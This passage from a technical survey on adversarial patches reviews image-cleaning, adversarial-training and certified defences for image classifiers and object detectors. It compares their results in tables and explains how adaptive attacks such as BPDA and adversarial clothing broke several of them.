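None of these cases is a documented use of an adversarial patch to cause harm. The tests on cars were experiments by security researchers, and the clothes are an art project and a commercial venture for people who object to surveillance. Tesla said in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected by any of the research" in Keen Lab's report. This is relevant evidence, but Tesla has an interest in the claim, which covers only that report's attacks up to that date.

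The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes Tencent Keen Security Lab's announcement as Report 1519, although the announcement describes a demonstration, not an accident. An entry in an incident database is therefore not proof of harm, and anyone counting attacks from such records would have to separate research from malicious use.

The lack of a documented case here doesn't prove that no attack has happened. Only a systematic search of accident, police and manufacturers' records could support that claim, and even those records might miss some attacks. A driver may not notice that the car has failed to display a speed limit, and no alarm goes off when a camera fails to detect a person. To attribute a crash to an attack, investigators would need to recover the pattern and show that the same system recognises the sign or lane correctly without it.

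## Practical defences and the attacks that broke them

The first defences against patches appeared in 2018, soon after Brown and colleagues' sticker and LaVAN. They leave the classifier unchanged and try to clean each image before classification. To find the patch, they look for unusually large gradients of the loss or unusually noisy pixels, which are traces of the optimisation that produced it.

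### Digital watermarking

Jamie Hayes proposed a defence called digital watermarking in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018). It computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's loss, and looks for an unusually dense cluster of large values. It then masks that region or fills it in, and despite its name it adds no watermark. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) summarises Hayes's results on 400 ImageNet photographs. With patches covering 2% of the image, the defended VGG19 classifier was right 63% of the time, but the defence reduced its accuracy on clean images by 12%.

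The defence loses accuracy on clean images because, when there is no patch, the saliency map usually highlights the main object, and the defence erases it. Muzammal Naseer, Salman Khan and Fatih Porikli tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Local Gradients Smoothing*. The defended Inception v3 was more accurate on images carrying a LaVAN patch (67.70%) than on clean ones (52.77%). *Jujutsu* (2021) criticises defences with fixed thresholds in general for losing accuracy on clean images, because natural features can exceed the thresholds too.

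### Local gradient smoothing

Naseer and colleagues' defence uses only the image, with no information from the network. It relies on the image gradient, which measures how sharply the colour changes from one pixel to the next.

1. At each pixel, calculate the size of the change, $\|\nabla x\|=\sqrt{(\partial x/\partial a)^2+(\partial x/\partial b)^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions.
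2. Rescale the results so that the smallest value in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
3. Divide this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Keep the blocks whose average exceeds 0.1 and set the others to zero. Call the result $g(x)$.
4. Darken the image wherever $g$ is above zero:

$$T(x)=x\odot\big(1-\lambda\,g(x)\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength, and the product $\lambda g$ is capped at 1. At the strongest setting, $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel with $g=0.2$ keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. Step 3 reduces the damage to the rest of the picture, where most edges are isolated.

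The table gives Inception v3's accuracy under LaVAN's attack. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

| Defence | No patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77% | 67.70% | 66.19% | 64.57% |
| Median filter | 70.59% | 63.90% | 62.15% | 59.81% |
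| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% | 33.72% | 22.04% |

Naseer and colleagues also prepared 1,000 images with a patch that made the network classify them as "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. Smoothing restored the correct label for 90.5% of the images, and digital watermarking did so for 80%.

### How adaptive attacks broke both

In all these tests, the attacker computed the patch for the undefended network. An adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step $T$ in the optimisation and raises the loss $J(f(T(x')),y)$ of the whole system. This requires a gradient through $T$, but a rule that either keeps a block or drops it has no useful gradient. A standard solution is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real cleaning step when computing the output but replaces it with a simpler function, usually $T(x)=x$, when backpropagating.

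Naseer and colleagues tested their smoothing defence against BPDA on 1,000 images, with patches covering 2% of the image. The attack succeeded 88% of the time against the undefended network, 25.6% against digital watermarking and 18% against smoothing. They concluded that smoothing resisted BPDA because it left little gradient activity in the patch for the attack to use.

Chiang and colleagues first reproduced the high accuracies under ordinary attacks, then attacked each defence directly. They used BPDA against digital watermarking, and for the smoothing defence they backpropagated through the smoothing operation itself. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with the patches always in a corner, as in the original tests.

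| Defence | Attacker | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 pixels | 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The derivative of the smoothing step helps to explain why the earlier test missed this. For a single pixel, it is

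$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}=1-\lambda g-\lambda x\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

BPDA replaces the whole expression with 1, which discards the last term. The attacker could use that term to make the pattern smooth enough to get past the defence. BPDA also continues to produce updates for pixels that the defence has already turned black. The low success rate is therefore better evidence that the attack's gradients were poor than that no harmful patch existed.

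This can't explain the result for digital watermarking, because both groups attacked it with BPDA. But Naseer and colleagues tried to force a chosen label, whereas Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label, which is an easier goal. The two groups also tested that defence on different networks.

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) points out that Hayes's method has a more general weakness, since any patch that fools the rule for choosing the suspicious region defeats the whole defence. Chiang and colleagues responded to these failures with the first patch defence that has a mathematical guarantee. Other researchers kept the idea of cleaning the image but replaced the fixed rules with trained networks.

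### Finding and removing patches

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Their defence, SAC, blacks out the marked region and passes the image to an ordinary detector. They first trained the segmenter on 55,000 images with ready-made patches. Then they attacked it to find patches it would miss, and trained it on those too. This second stage needs no object labels, because the researchers know where they put each patch.

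The segmenter may still leave gaps, so a second step completes the shape. Suppose the patch is a square of side $s$. SAC considers every such square $Q$ in the image and covers the whole square if

$$d_H(\hat M,Q)\le\gamma s^2$$

Here $\hat M$ is the segmenter's mask and $d_H$ counts the pixels on which the two masks differ. If the true patch's mask is within this distance of $\hat M$, SAC is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. With $s=100$ and $\gamma=0.2$, for example, the segmenter could get 2,000 pixels wrong. The guarantee doesn't apply if an attacker causes more errors than this limit allows. When the patch size is unknown, SAC tries several sizes, up to 125 pixels a side in the COCO tests.

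The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN on COCO images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

| Defence | No patch | Attack on the detector only | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Most of SAC's resistance to adaptive attacks came from attacking its segmenter during training. When the segmenter was trained only on ready-made patches, mAP under adaptive attack was 18.7. Adding attacks aimed at the segmenter itself raised mAP to 40.5, and shape completion accounted for the remaining gain.

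Liu, Levine and colleagues also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches from a public collection, APRICOT. SAC reduced the rate at which the detector reported the attacker's chosen object from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successes to 3. The printed patches rarely worked against this detector even without SAC, so the defence had little room to improve the result.

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar method without assuming a patch shape. Because patches tend to be "highly textured", it trains a network to find their pixels and paints over them with the average colour of the training images. The paper's adaptive attack uses BPDA, replacing the yes-or-no decision at each pixel with a smooth curve. On ImageNet with 2% patches, a standard attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 81.62% to 14.35%. PatchZero restored it to 75.60%, but to only 55.46% under the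 adaptive attack. For a detector on Pascal VOC, AP fell from 49.2 on clean images to 6.5 under attack. The defence raised it to 41.5 against a standard attack and 35.1 against an adaptive one. Even a perfect mask gave only 43.0, because the patch still covered part of the scene.

PatchZero sometimes missed a patch whose texture resembled the background. Attackers exploit this weakness with patches that look like ordinary pictures. A network trained to find patches of noise is unlikely to mark a picture of a dog on someone's shirt.

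Full-garment textures are not square and are often too large for SAC's list of sizes. Removing them completely would also remove most of the person, leaving the detector with only the head, hands and shoes. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test both defences on rendered people in adversarial clothes. The detector's AP for "person" was 0.6 or lower in every case, so neither defence gave useful protection.

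### The 2025 benchmark and natural-looking patches

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They made 94 patches using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, then pasted each patch into 1,000 images to produce 94,000 patched images.

AP for "person" under hiding attacks, averaged over the detectors, was 30.74 with no defence. The best three defences scored almost the same. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary images, reached 76.53. PAD, which segments the image with a large general-purpose model, reached 76.12, and NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, reached 75.94. SAC reached 60.88. PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car.

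Local gradient smoothing had been broken by Chiang and colleagues five years earlier, but it scored 71.58, well ahead of SAC. The main comparison used patches computed for the undefended detectors, so it measures protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

The benchmark also tests the defences against natural-looking patches. The table uses AP for "person" to compare Thys and colleagues' patch with Hu and colleagues' GAN patch and the diffusion-model patch from *Diffusion to Confusion*.

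| Defence | Thys and colleagues' patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
| SAC | 52.37 | 73.47 | 71.42 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 81.26 | 74.01 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 83.15 | 84.59 |
| NutNet | 72.32 | 80.50 | 81.32 |

SAC gave almost no protection against the two natural-looking patches. But these patches were weak attacks even without a defence, as the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength would suggest. The detectors found people more reliably under the GAN patch with no defence than under Thys and colleagues' patch with SAC.

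Zheng and colleagues concluded that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because a defence trained on one distribution of patches doesn't recognise patches from another. Earlier researchers had thought the cause was the patches' high-frequency content, the fine detail, which resembles the surroundings. But when Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of five kinds of patch, they found little difference at high frequencies between natural-looking patches and the others. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a neural network. The noisy patches were close to one another, and the natural-looking ones were further away.

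If so, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, NAPGuard and a third defence, Ad-YOLO, on part of their collection and report an average gain of 15.09 points of AP over 21 combinations of defence and attack. The median gain was about 8 points. More than a fifth of the total gain came from one combination, in which SAC's AP against a patch missing from the training data rose from 4.17 to 71.29.

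These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. NAPGuard gained more against the diffusion patch (14 points) than against Thys and colleagues' patch (7 points), as the explanation would suggest, but SAC gained less against the diffusion patch (8 points) than against Thys and colleagues' (17 points). More training data could also help for reasons unrelated to natural appearance. A better test would change a patch's high-frequency content while keeping its other features as similar as possible, and check whether the defences still missed it.

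### Training the model on patches

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. During training, an inner search looks for the patch that harms the current model most, and the outer step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to resist that patch:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta\odot M),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ limits the change $\delta$ to one region. Each change to the weights creates new weak points, so adversarial training has to keep searching for new patches. If each search takes 30 gradient steps, every model update needs about 30 extra passes through the network. Liu, Levine and colleagues trained a detector this way on COCO. Each pass through the data took 32 hours on ten graphics processors, so ten passes would take more than 13 days. The training raised mAP under attack with 100-pixel patches only from 14.4 to 18.6, and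 lowered mAP on clean images from 49.0 to 40.2.

The early work dealt with classifiers. The methods in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2020) and *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) searched for the most harmful position and pattern. According to Li and colleagues, Rao and colleagues' method runs the network several times in a single step to compare positions. That is manageable for a photograph with one main object, but a street scene may contain ten people, each needing a separate search.

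Xu, Xiao and colleagues report that, on a collection of aerial photographs, adversarial training raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 3.0% to 71.8% but cut its accuracy on clean images from 92.9% to 83.9%. PatchZero reached 81.2% under a stronger, adaptive attack, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Li and colleagues designed PBCAT to make patch training practical for detectors. For each image, the method works as follows.

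1. Choose a random square inside each object's box, with a side about 28% of the box's diagonal. Half of the objects, chosen at random, get no patch.
2. Divide each square into 64 smaller ones and keep the 32 with the largest average gradient, where a change would do most harm.
3. Add strong noise to those small squares, up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255, and faint noise of up to 4 to the whole image.
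4. Use the same backward pass to update both the noise and the detector's weights, and repeat this eight times before moving on.

Step 2 uses a gradient that training needs anyway to find a position, which avoids a slow search. Step 4 comes from an earlier method called FreeAT and brings the amount of computation close to that of normal training. The faint noise prepares the detector for attacks on large areas. Strong noise over large areas made training fail, perhaps because too little of the object remained visible.

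The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for the "person" class. All the attacks were digital and adaptive. The two clothing textures, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, appeared on rendered people. Jedi is a defence that finds and fills in regions whose pixel values are unusually unpredictable. The training with faint noise alone follows an earlier method, AdvOD.

| Defence | Photographs, clean | Thys and colleagues' patch | Rendered people, clean | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
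|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 95.9 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| PatchZero | 96.2 | 38.5 | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training with faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT was the strongest defence against all three attacks and lowered AP on clean photographs by less than a point. (Two other tables in the paper give 63.3 instead of 60.2 for AdvTexture.) Surprisingly, training with faint noise alone, a method not designed for patches, protected against adversarial clothing far better than any of the cleaning or filtering defences.

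Training on square patches alone was ineffective, with an AP of 35.4 against Thys and colleagues' patch and 1.6 or lower against the clothes. Adding faint noise raised AP to 72.8 against the patch and about 20 to 25 against the clothes. Choosing the small squares by gradient produced most of the remaining gain against the clothes. The benefit also varied between detectors. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based model, PBCAT's AP was 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

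### One set of clothes against nine defences

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Wei Zhang and colleagues first tested an enlarged ordinary patch against a defence by Yu and colleagues that caps the length of feature vectors. At the usual patch size, the defence kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. When the patch's sides were 1.5 times as long, an adaptive attack eliminated this advantage.

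A person can't carry a board that large without being noticed, so Zhang and colleagues used clothes instead. They optimised every pixel of a texture on a 3D model of a person, without trying to make it look natural. They also shifted the texture slightly at each step, because clothes sit differently on different bodies.

The researchers made four sets of shirt and trousers. Three sets each targeted a different version of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one trained with faint noise, and one protected by feature clipping. The fourth set targeted all three versions. Two people, between 178 and 188 cm tall, turned in a circle 4 metres from a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if no "person" box with more than 50% confidence matched the wearer's position. The reported percentages are consistent with 128 frames for each set.

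| Defence on the detector | Clothes for undefended detector | Clothes for adversarial training | Clothes for feature clipping | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training with faint noise | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| Feature clipping | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
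| IDBD (removes unpredictable, noisy regions) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE (finds and clips unusual features) | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| UDF (adds a trained frame round the image) | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

The set made for all three detectors succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence, and more than 80% of the time when the wearer faced the camera. SAC and NAPGuard match the undefended detector in every column, so they probably found nothing to remove. In digital tests with a random texture on the clothes, SAC lowered the detector's AP from 88.52 to 48.46.

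The fourth set of clothes was designed against only adversarial training and feature clipping. Its success against the other seven defences was a transfer attack, so clothes designed for one of those defences might do even better. However, only two people of similar height took part, and the physical tests had no control with ordinary clothes. But the adversarially trained model is unlikely to have simply struggled with patterned clothes, because in digital tests it detected people in random textures with an AP of 93.72.

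### What still helps against an informed attacker

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks against the defences in their benchmark. PAD held up well, but SAC was easy to bypass, contrary to its developers' results. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. They found that the random output of DIFFender's diffusion model similarly helped it resist attack.

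Neither explanation is reassuring, because local gradient smoothing also appeared strong when its attackers had poor gradients, and an attacker can deal with randomness by averaging over many runs, as in expectation over transformation. PAD also did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

There is better reason to expect Jedi to resist adaptive patches. If a patch needs unpredictable pixel values to work, avoiding them makes it weaker. Jedi's AP of 64.4 against Thys and colleagues' patch is consistent with this, and was the best result in Li and colleagues' tests for any defence without adversarial training. But Jedi failed against adversarial clothing, which gives the attacker a much larger area to work with.

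PBCAT has the best results under adaptive attack, though its figures for clothing may be too optimistic. The older training with faint noise had an AP of 30.5 against AdvTexture and 39.6 against AdvCaT, but only 5.97 against an adaptive texture that Zhang and colleagues could optimise pixel by pixel. They did not test PBCAT against it. Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four videos of people in adversarial clothes and report that it detected the wearers in most frames, but those clothes came from earlier studies and were not designed to fool PBCAT.

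Adversarial training still makes an attacker's task harder. Clothes designed for the undefended detector hid their wearers from that detector in 96.09% of frames, but from the adversarially trained one in only 5.47%. Zhang and colleagues needed full access to the defended model to compute a new texture that raised the second figure to 76.56%, and someone buying a ready-made shirt wouldn't have that access.

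## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A failed attack shows only that a defence resists that particular attack. After breaking local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking, Chiang and colleagues therefore looked for a proof that would cover every possible patch.

The proof deals with one image at a time. Let $\mathcal A(x)$ be the set of all images that an attacker can make from $x$ by replacing the contents of one region of a stated size and shape, at any position. A defended classifier $D$ is certifiably robust on an image $x$ of class $y$ if

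$$D(x')=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in\mathcal A(x)$$

The guarantee must hold against every possible patch, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Nobody can check this by trying each patch, because a 32 by 32 pixel colour patch can hold $256^{3072}$ different patterns at each position. Every certified defence therefore needs a method that covers all the patterns at once.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) separates the inference procedure, which classifies images in use, from the certification procedure, which is only for evaluation. Certification usually needs the image's true label, so a car with a certified classifier doesn't get a guarantee for each frame. Its makers know only how often the proof succeeded on their test images. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, for images that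 already contain a patch.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, while any real attack gives an upper bound. *PatchCleanser* reports both for its defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack with 100 steps at one random position reduced accuracy to 77.2%, and one with 200 steps at ten positions reduced it to 69.9%. Certified accuracy was 63.6%. A stronger attack might reduce accuracy below 69.9%, but no patch of the stated size can reduce it below 63.6% on those photographs.

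### Interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. For a patch at a given position, every pixel under the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its actual value. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer have intervals with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$. With weights $W$ and biases $b$, the layer's outputs have

$$\text{midpoints } W\mu+b,\qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\rho$$

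For example, if a neuron computes $2a-3b$, the patch covers $a$, which can then take any value from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 0.5, the output lies between $-1.5$ and $0.5$. For an activation function that never decreases, the calculation only has to apply the function to both ends of the interval.

At the last layer, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score for the correct class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, no patch at that position can give another class a higher score. The calculation must also cover every other position, and a 5×5-pixel patch has $(32-5+1)^2=784$ possible positions in a 32×32-pixel image.

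These intervals are usually much too wide because the calculation lets every neuron reach its worst value at once, although no single patch may be able to cause that. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow, with a loss based on the worst-case gap between the correct class and each other class. Training small networks on every patch position took an average of about 46 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Sampling a few positions took far less computation, so the researchers could train a larger network.

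The larger network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% against 5 by 5 patches, but its clean accuracy was only 47.8%, compared with about 89% for the same design with ordinary training. Even so, a weak guarantee can be better than a defence that adaptive attacks break. In a comparison on smaller networks, 24.9% of images had a certificate, while adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to 0.5% with local gradient smoothing and 15.6% with digital watermarking.

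Chiang and colleagues wrote that their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) bounds the network's outputs with a different technique, semidefinite relaxation, which comes from mathematical optimisation.

### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limited how much of the image each prediction can depend on. Their classifier takes one vertical strip at a time, $s$ pixels wide, with the rest of the image blanked out. It classifies a strip starting at each column, and strips that run past the right edge continue from the left. The final output is the class predicted for the most strips.

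Suppose a patch $m$ pixels wide starts at column $i$. A strip that starts at column $j$ touches the patch only if

$$i-s+1\le j\le i+m-1$$

This range contains $m+s-1$ columns, so the patch can affect at most $m+s-1$ votes. In the worst case, each of those strips switches its vote from the correct class to the same rival, which reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore safe if the vote count $n_c$ for the correct class $c$ satisfies

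$$n_c\ge n_{c'}+\mathbf 1_{c>c'}+2(m+s-1)$$

for every other class $c'$. The term $\mathbf 1_{c>c'}$ deals with ties, which go to whichever class comes first in the list. It adds one vote to the required lead if the rival would win a tie.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used strips four pixels wide. A five-pixel patch touches eight of the 32 strips, so the correct class needs a lead of at least 16 votes. If it wins by 24 to 8, the worst patch switches eight votes and produces a tie of 16 to 16, which is decided by the order of the classes. A win by 25 to 7 is safe regardless of that order. In practice, a strip may also abstain or vote for several classes, and the same proof applies.

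The strip method certified 57.58% of CIFAR-10 images, with a clean accuracy of 83.82%. Training took about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 15.4 for Chiang and colleagues' best network. Part of the improvement came from checking every strip, whereas earlier voting methods sampled random parts of the image and had to allow for sampling error. A version that sampled strips at random certified only 50.38% of the validation images, compared with 58.08% for the full version.

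On ImageNet, a 42-pixel patch can touch 66 of the 25-pixel strips, so the required lead is 132 votes. Certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. The certified accuracy is almost the same as the 14% that local gradient smoothing retained under Chiang and colleagues' attack, but it is a guaranteed minimum for the test images, while a better attack could lower the 14%.

A narrow strip is less likely to overlap the patch, but it shows the classifier less of the object. Vision transformers seem to cope better with this limited view. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that Smoothed ViT, which combines vision transformers with this kind of voting, achieves higher certified accuracy with less computation and without a large loss of clean accuracy.

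### Small receptive fields and masking

PatchGuard, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, builds on their finding that patches create a few extremely large feature values. It limits how many features a patch can reach, then removes the most suspicious ones.

Their main version uses BagNet, a network similar to ResNet-50 but with many of its 3 by 3 filters reduced to single pixels. Each feature then depends on only 17 by 17 pixels of the image. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring features are $s$ pixels apart, the patch can affect a square of features with at most

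$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features on each side. With a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel receptive field and a spacing of eight pixels, $w$ is 6.

For each class, PatchGuard sets negative evidence to zero, deletes the $w$ by $w$ window with the most evidence for that class, and adds up the rest. Suppose the features outside the patch's window give a wrong class a total of $t$, the attacker adds $e$ inside that window, and the deleted window contains $e'$. The wrong class then ends up with $t+e-e'$. The defence always deletes the window with the most evidence, so $e'\ge e$, and the total can't exceed $t$, whatever values the attacker creates.

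The attacker can also reduce the evidence for the correct class to zero inside the patch's window. The defence may then delete a second window of genuine evidence, which leaves the correct class with its lowest possible score. The image is certified if, for every position of the patch's window, no wrong class's maximum score exceeds this minimum.

PatchGuard certified 26.0% of ImageNet photographs against patches covering 2% of the pixels, almost twice the rate for strip voting. Its accuracy on images without a patch was only 54.6%, because a network that processes only small pieces of an image lacks information about the object's overall shape.

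### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser removes this restriction by masking the image instead of the features, so it works with any classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence uses a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the result. If all the predictions agree, output that label.
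2. Otherwise, find the most common label and list every mask that produced a different one. Call these the dissenting masks.
3. Keep one dissenting mask in place and add each mask in the set as a second mask. If all these predictions agree with the first dissenting label, output that label. If not, try the next dissenting mask.
4. If no dissenting mask passes this test, output the most common label from the first round.

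The second round is needed because most single masks leave the patch visible, so the attacker may control the most common label. The attacker can also produce wrong labels that disagree with the majority.

The guarantee requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice, which is equivalent to a single mask. The proof then rests on one fact. If a mask $m$ covers the whole patch, the attacked image and the clean image become identical:

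$$x'\odot m=x\odot m$$

Suppose the algorithm outputs a wrong label. It can do so only in step 1, 3 or 4.

Step 1 can return a wrong label only if all the single-mask predictions agree on it. This can't happen, because at least one mask covers the patch, and the classifier labels that masked image correctly.

Step 3 can return a wrong label only if the classifier predicts that label with a dissenting mask and again with every second mask added. One of the second masks covers the patch, which leaves the clean image with two masks on it. The classifier labels that image correctly, so the wrong label cannot pass this check.

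An attack could succeed in step 4 only if the most common label were wrong. The mask that covers the patch gave the correct label in step 1, so it would be a dissenting mask. Adding any second mask produces the same image as placing both masks on the clean image, and the predictions for all those images are correct. The first mask would therefore have passed the test in step 3, and the algorithm would not have reached step 4.

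All three cases lead to a contradiction, so the output is always correct for that image. An image that fails the two-mask test might still resist every patch, but it doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

### How many masks are enough?

To place $k$ masks along one side of an image $n$ pixels wide, for a patch up to $p$ pixels wide, *PatchCleanser* calculates the distance $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ as

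$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per side, the spacing is $\lceil193/6\rceil=33$ pixels and each mask is $32+33-1=64$ pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last one moved back to fit. The first mask covers a patch that starts at pixel 32, since both end at pixel 63, and the second mask covers a patch that starts at pixel 33.

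In two dimensions this gives $6\times6=36$ masks and $36\times35/2=630$ pairs of different masks, so certifying an image takes up to $36+630=666$ classifications. In the paper's small example, three masks protect a line of six pixels from a two-pixel patch. The formula gives the same spacing (two), mask width (three) and starting positions (0, 2 and 3) as the paper.

Each mask covers about 8% of the image, compared with 2% for the patch, and a pair can cover up to 16%. Using twelve masks per side would reduce the mask width to 48 pixels but produce 144 masks and 10,296 pairs.

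### Accuracy and computing cost

The table uses the figures from PatchCleanser's comparison. The patches cover 2.4% of the image on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 99.0% | none | 84.8% | none | 17 ms |
| Chiang and colleagues | 47.8% | 30.8% | not feasible | not feasible | not feasible |
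| Levine and Feizi | 83.9% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 83.9% | 47.3% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchGuard, strips | 84.6% | 57.7% | 43.6% | 15.7% | 4,918 ms |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer, 36 masks | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer, 4 masks | not reported | not reported | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier certified defence in the comparison. Much of this advantage comes from the underlying classifier, since the earlier methods couldn't use a modern one. The defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point but takes about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. Most clean images need only the first round of masking, but an attacker can force the second and slow the defence further.

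Certification rates also varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of some classes, including hamsters, but only 4% of the images of Appenzeller dogs. It generally did better on large objects, because a mask can completely hide a small one.

The classifier must also be trained on partly masked images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, PatchCleanser certified 0.9% of images with an ordinary ResNet and 65.3% with a ResNet trained on images with random squares blanked out.

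*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found the same problem with German traffic signs. Against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with a wide convolutional network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

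In a test with actual patches, accuracy was lower with the original PatchCleanser than with no defence (72.8% versus 76.1% on one network, 74.6% versus 76.6% on the other). After the new training, accuracy with the defence was 80.9% and 85.7%. The patches were digital and targeted the undefended network, so a patch designed against the defence might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified level. The results cover 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, and each network was trained only once.

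*CertMask* (2025) treats the choice of masks as a geometric covering problem. It reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier defences, with certification computation that grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. *PatchDEMUX* extends certification to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, and guarantees minimum values for precision and recall.

### Certificates for object detectors

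A detector outputs a list of boxes, so a guarantee for a single label is not enough. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first certified defence for detectors, which covers hiding attacks that use one patch. The defence combines an ordinary detector with a certified image classifier, adapted to estimate whether each part of the image contains an object.

DetectorGuard then compares the detector's boxes with the places where the adapted classifier finds an object. If the boxes account for all of these places, DetectorGuard outputs the boxes. If they leave a cluster of high objectness unexplained, it raises an alert.

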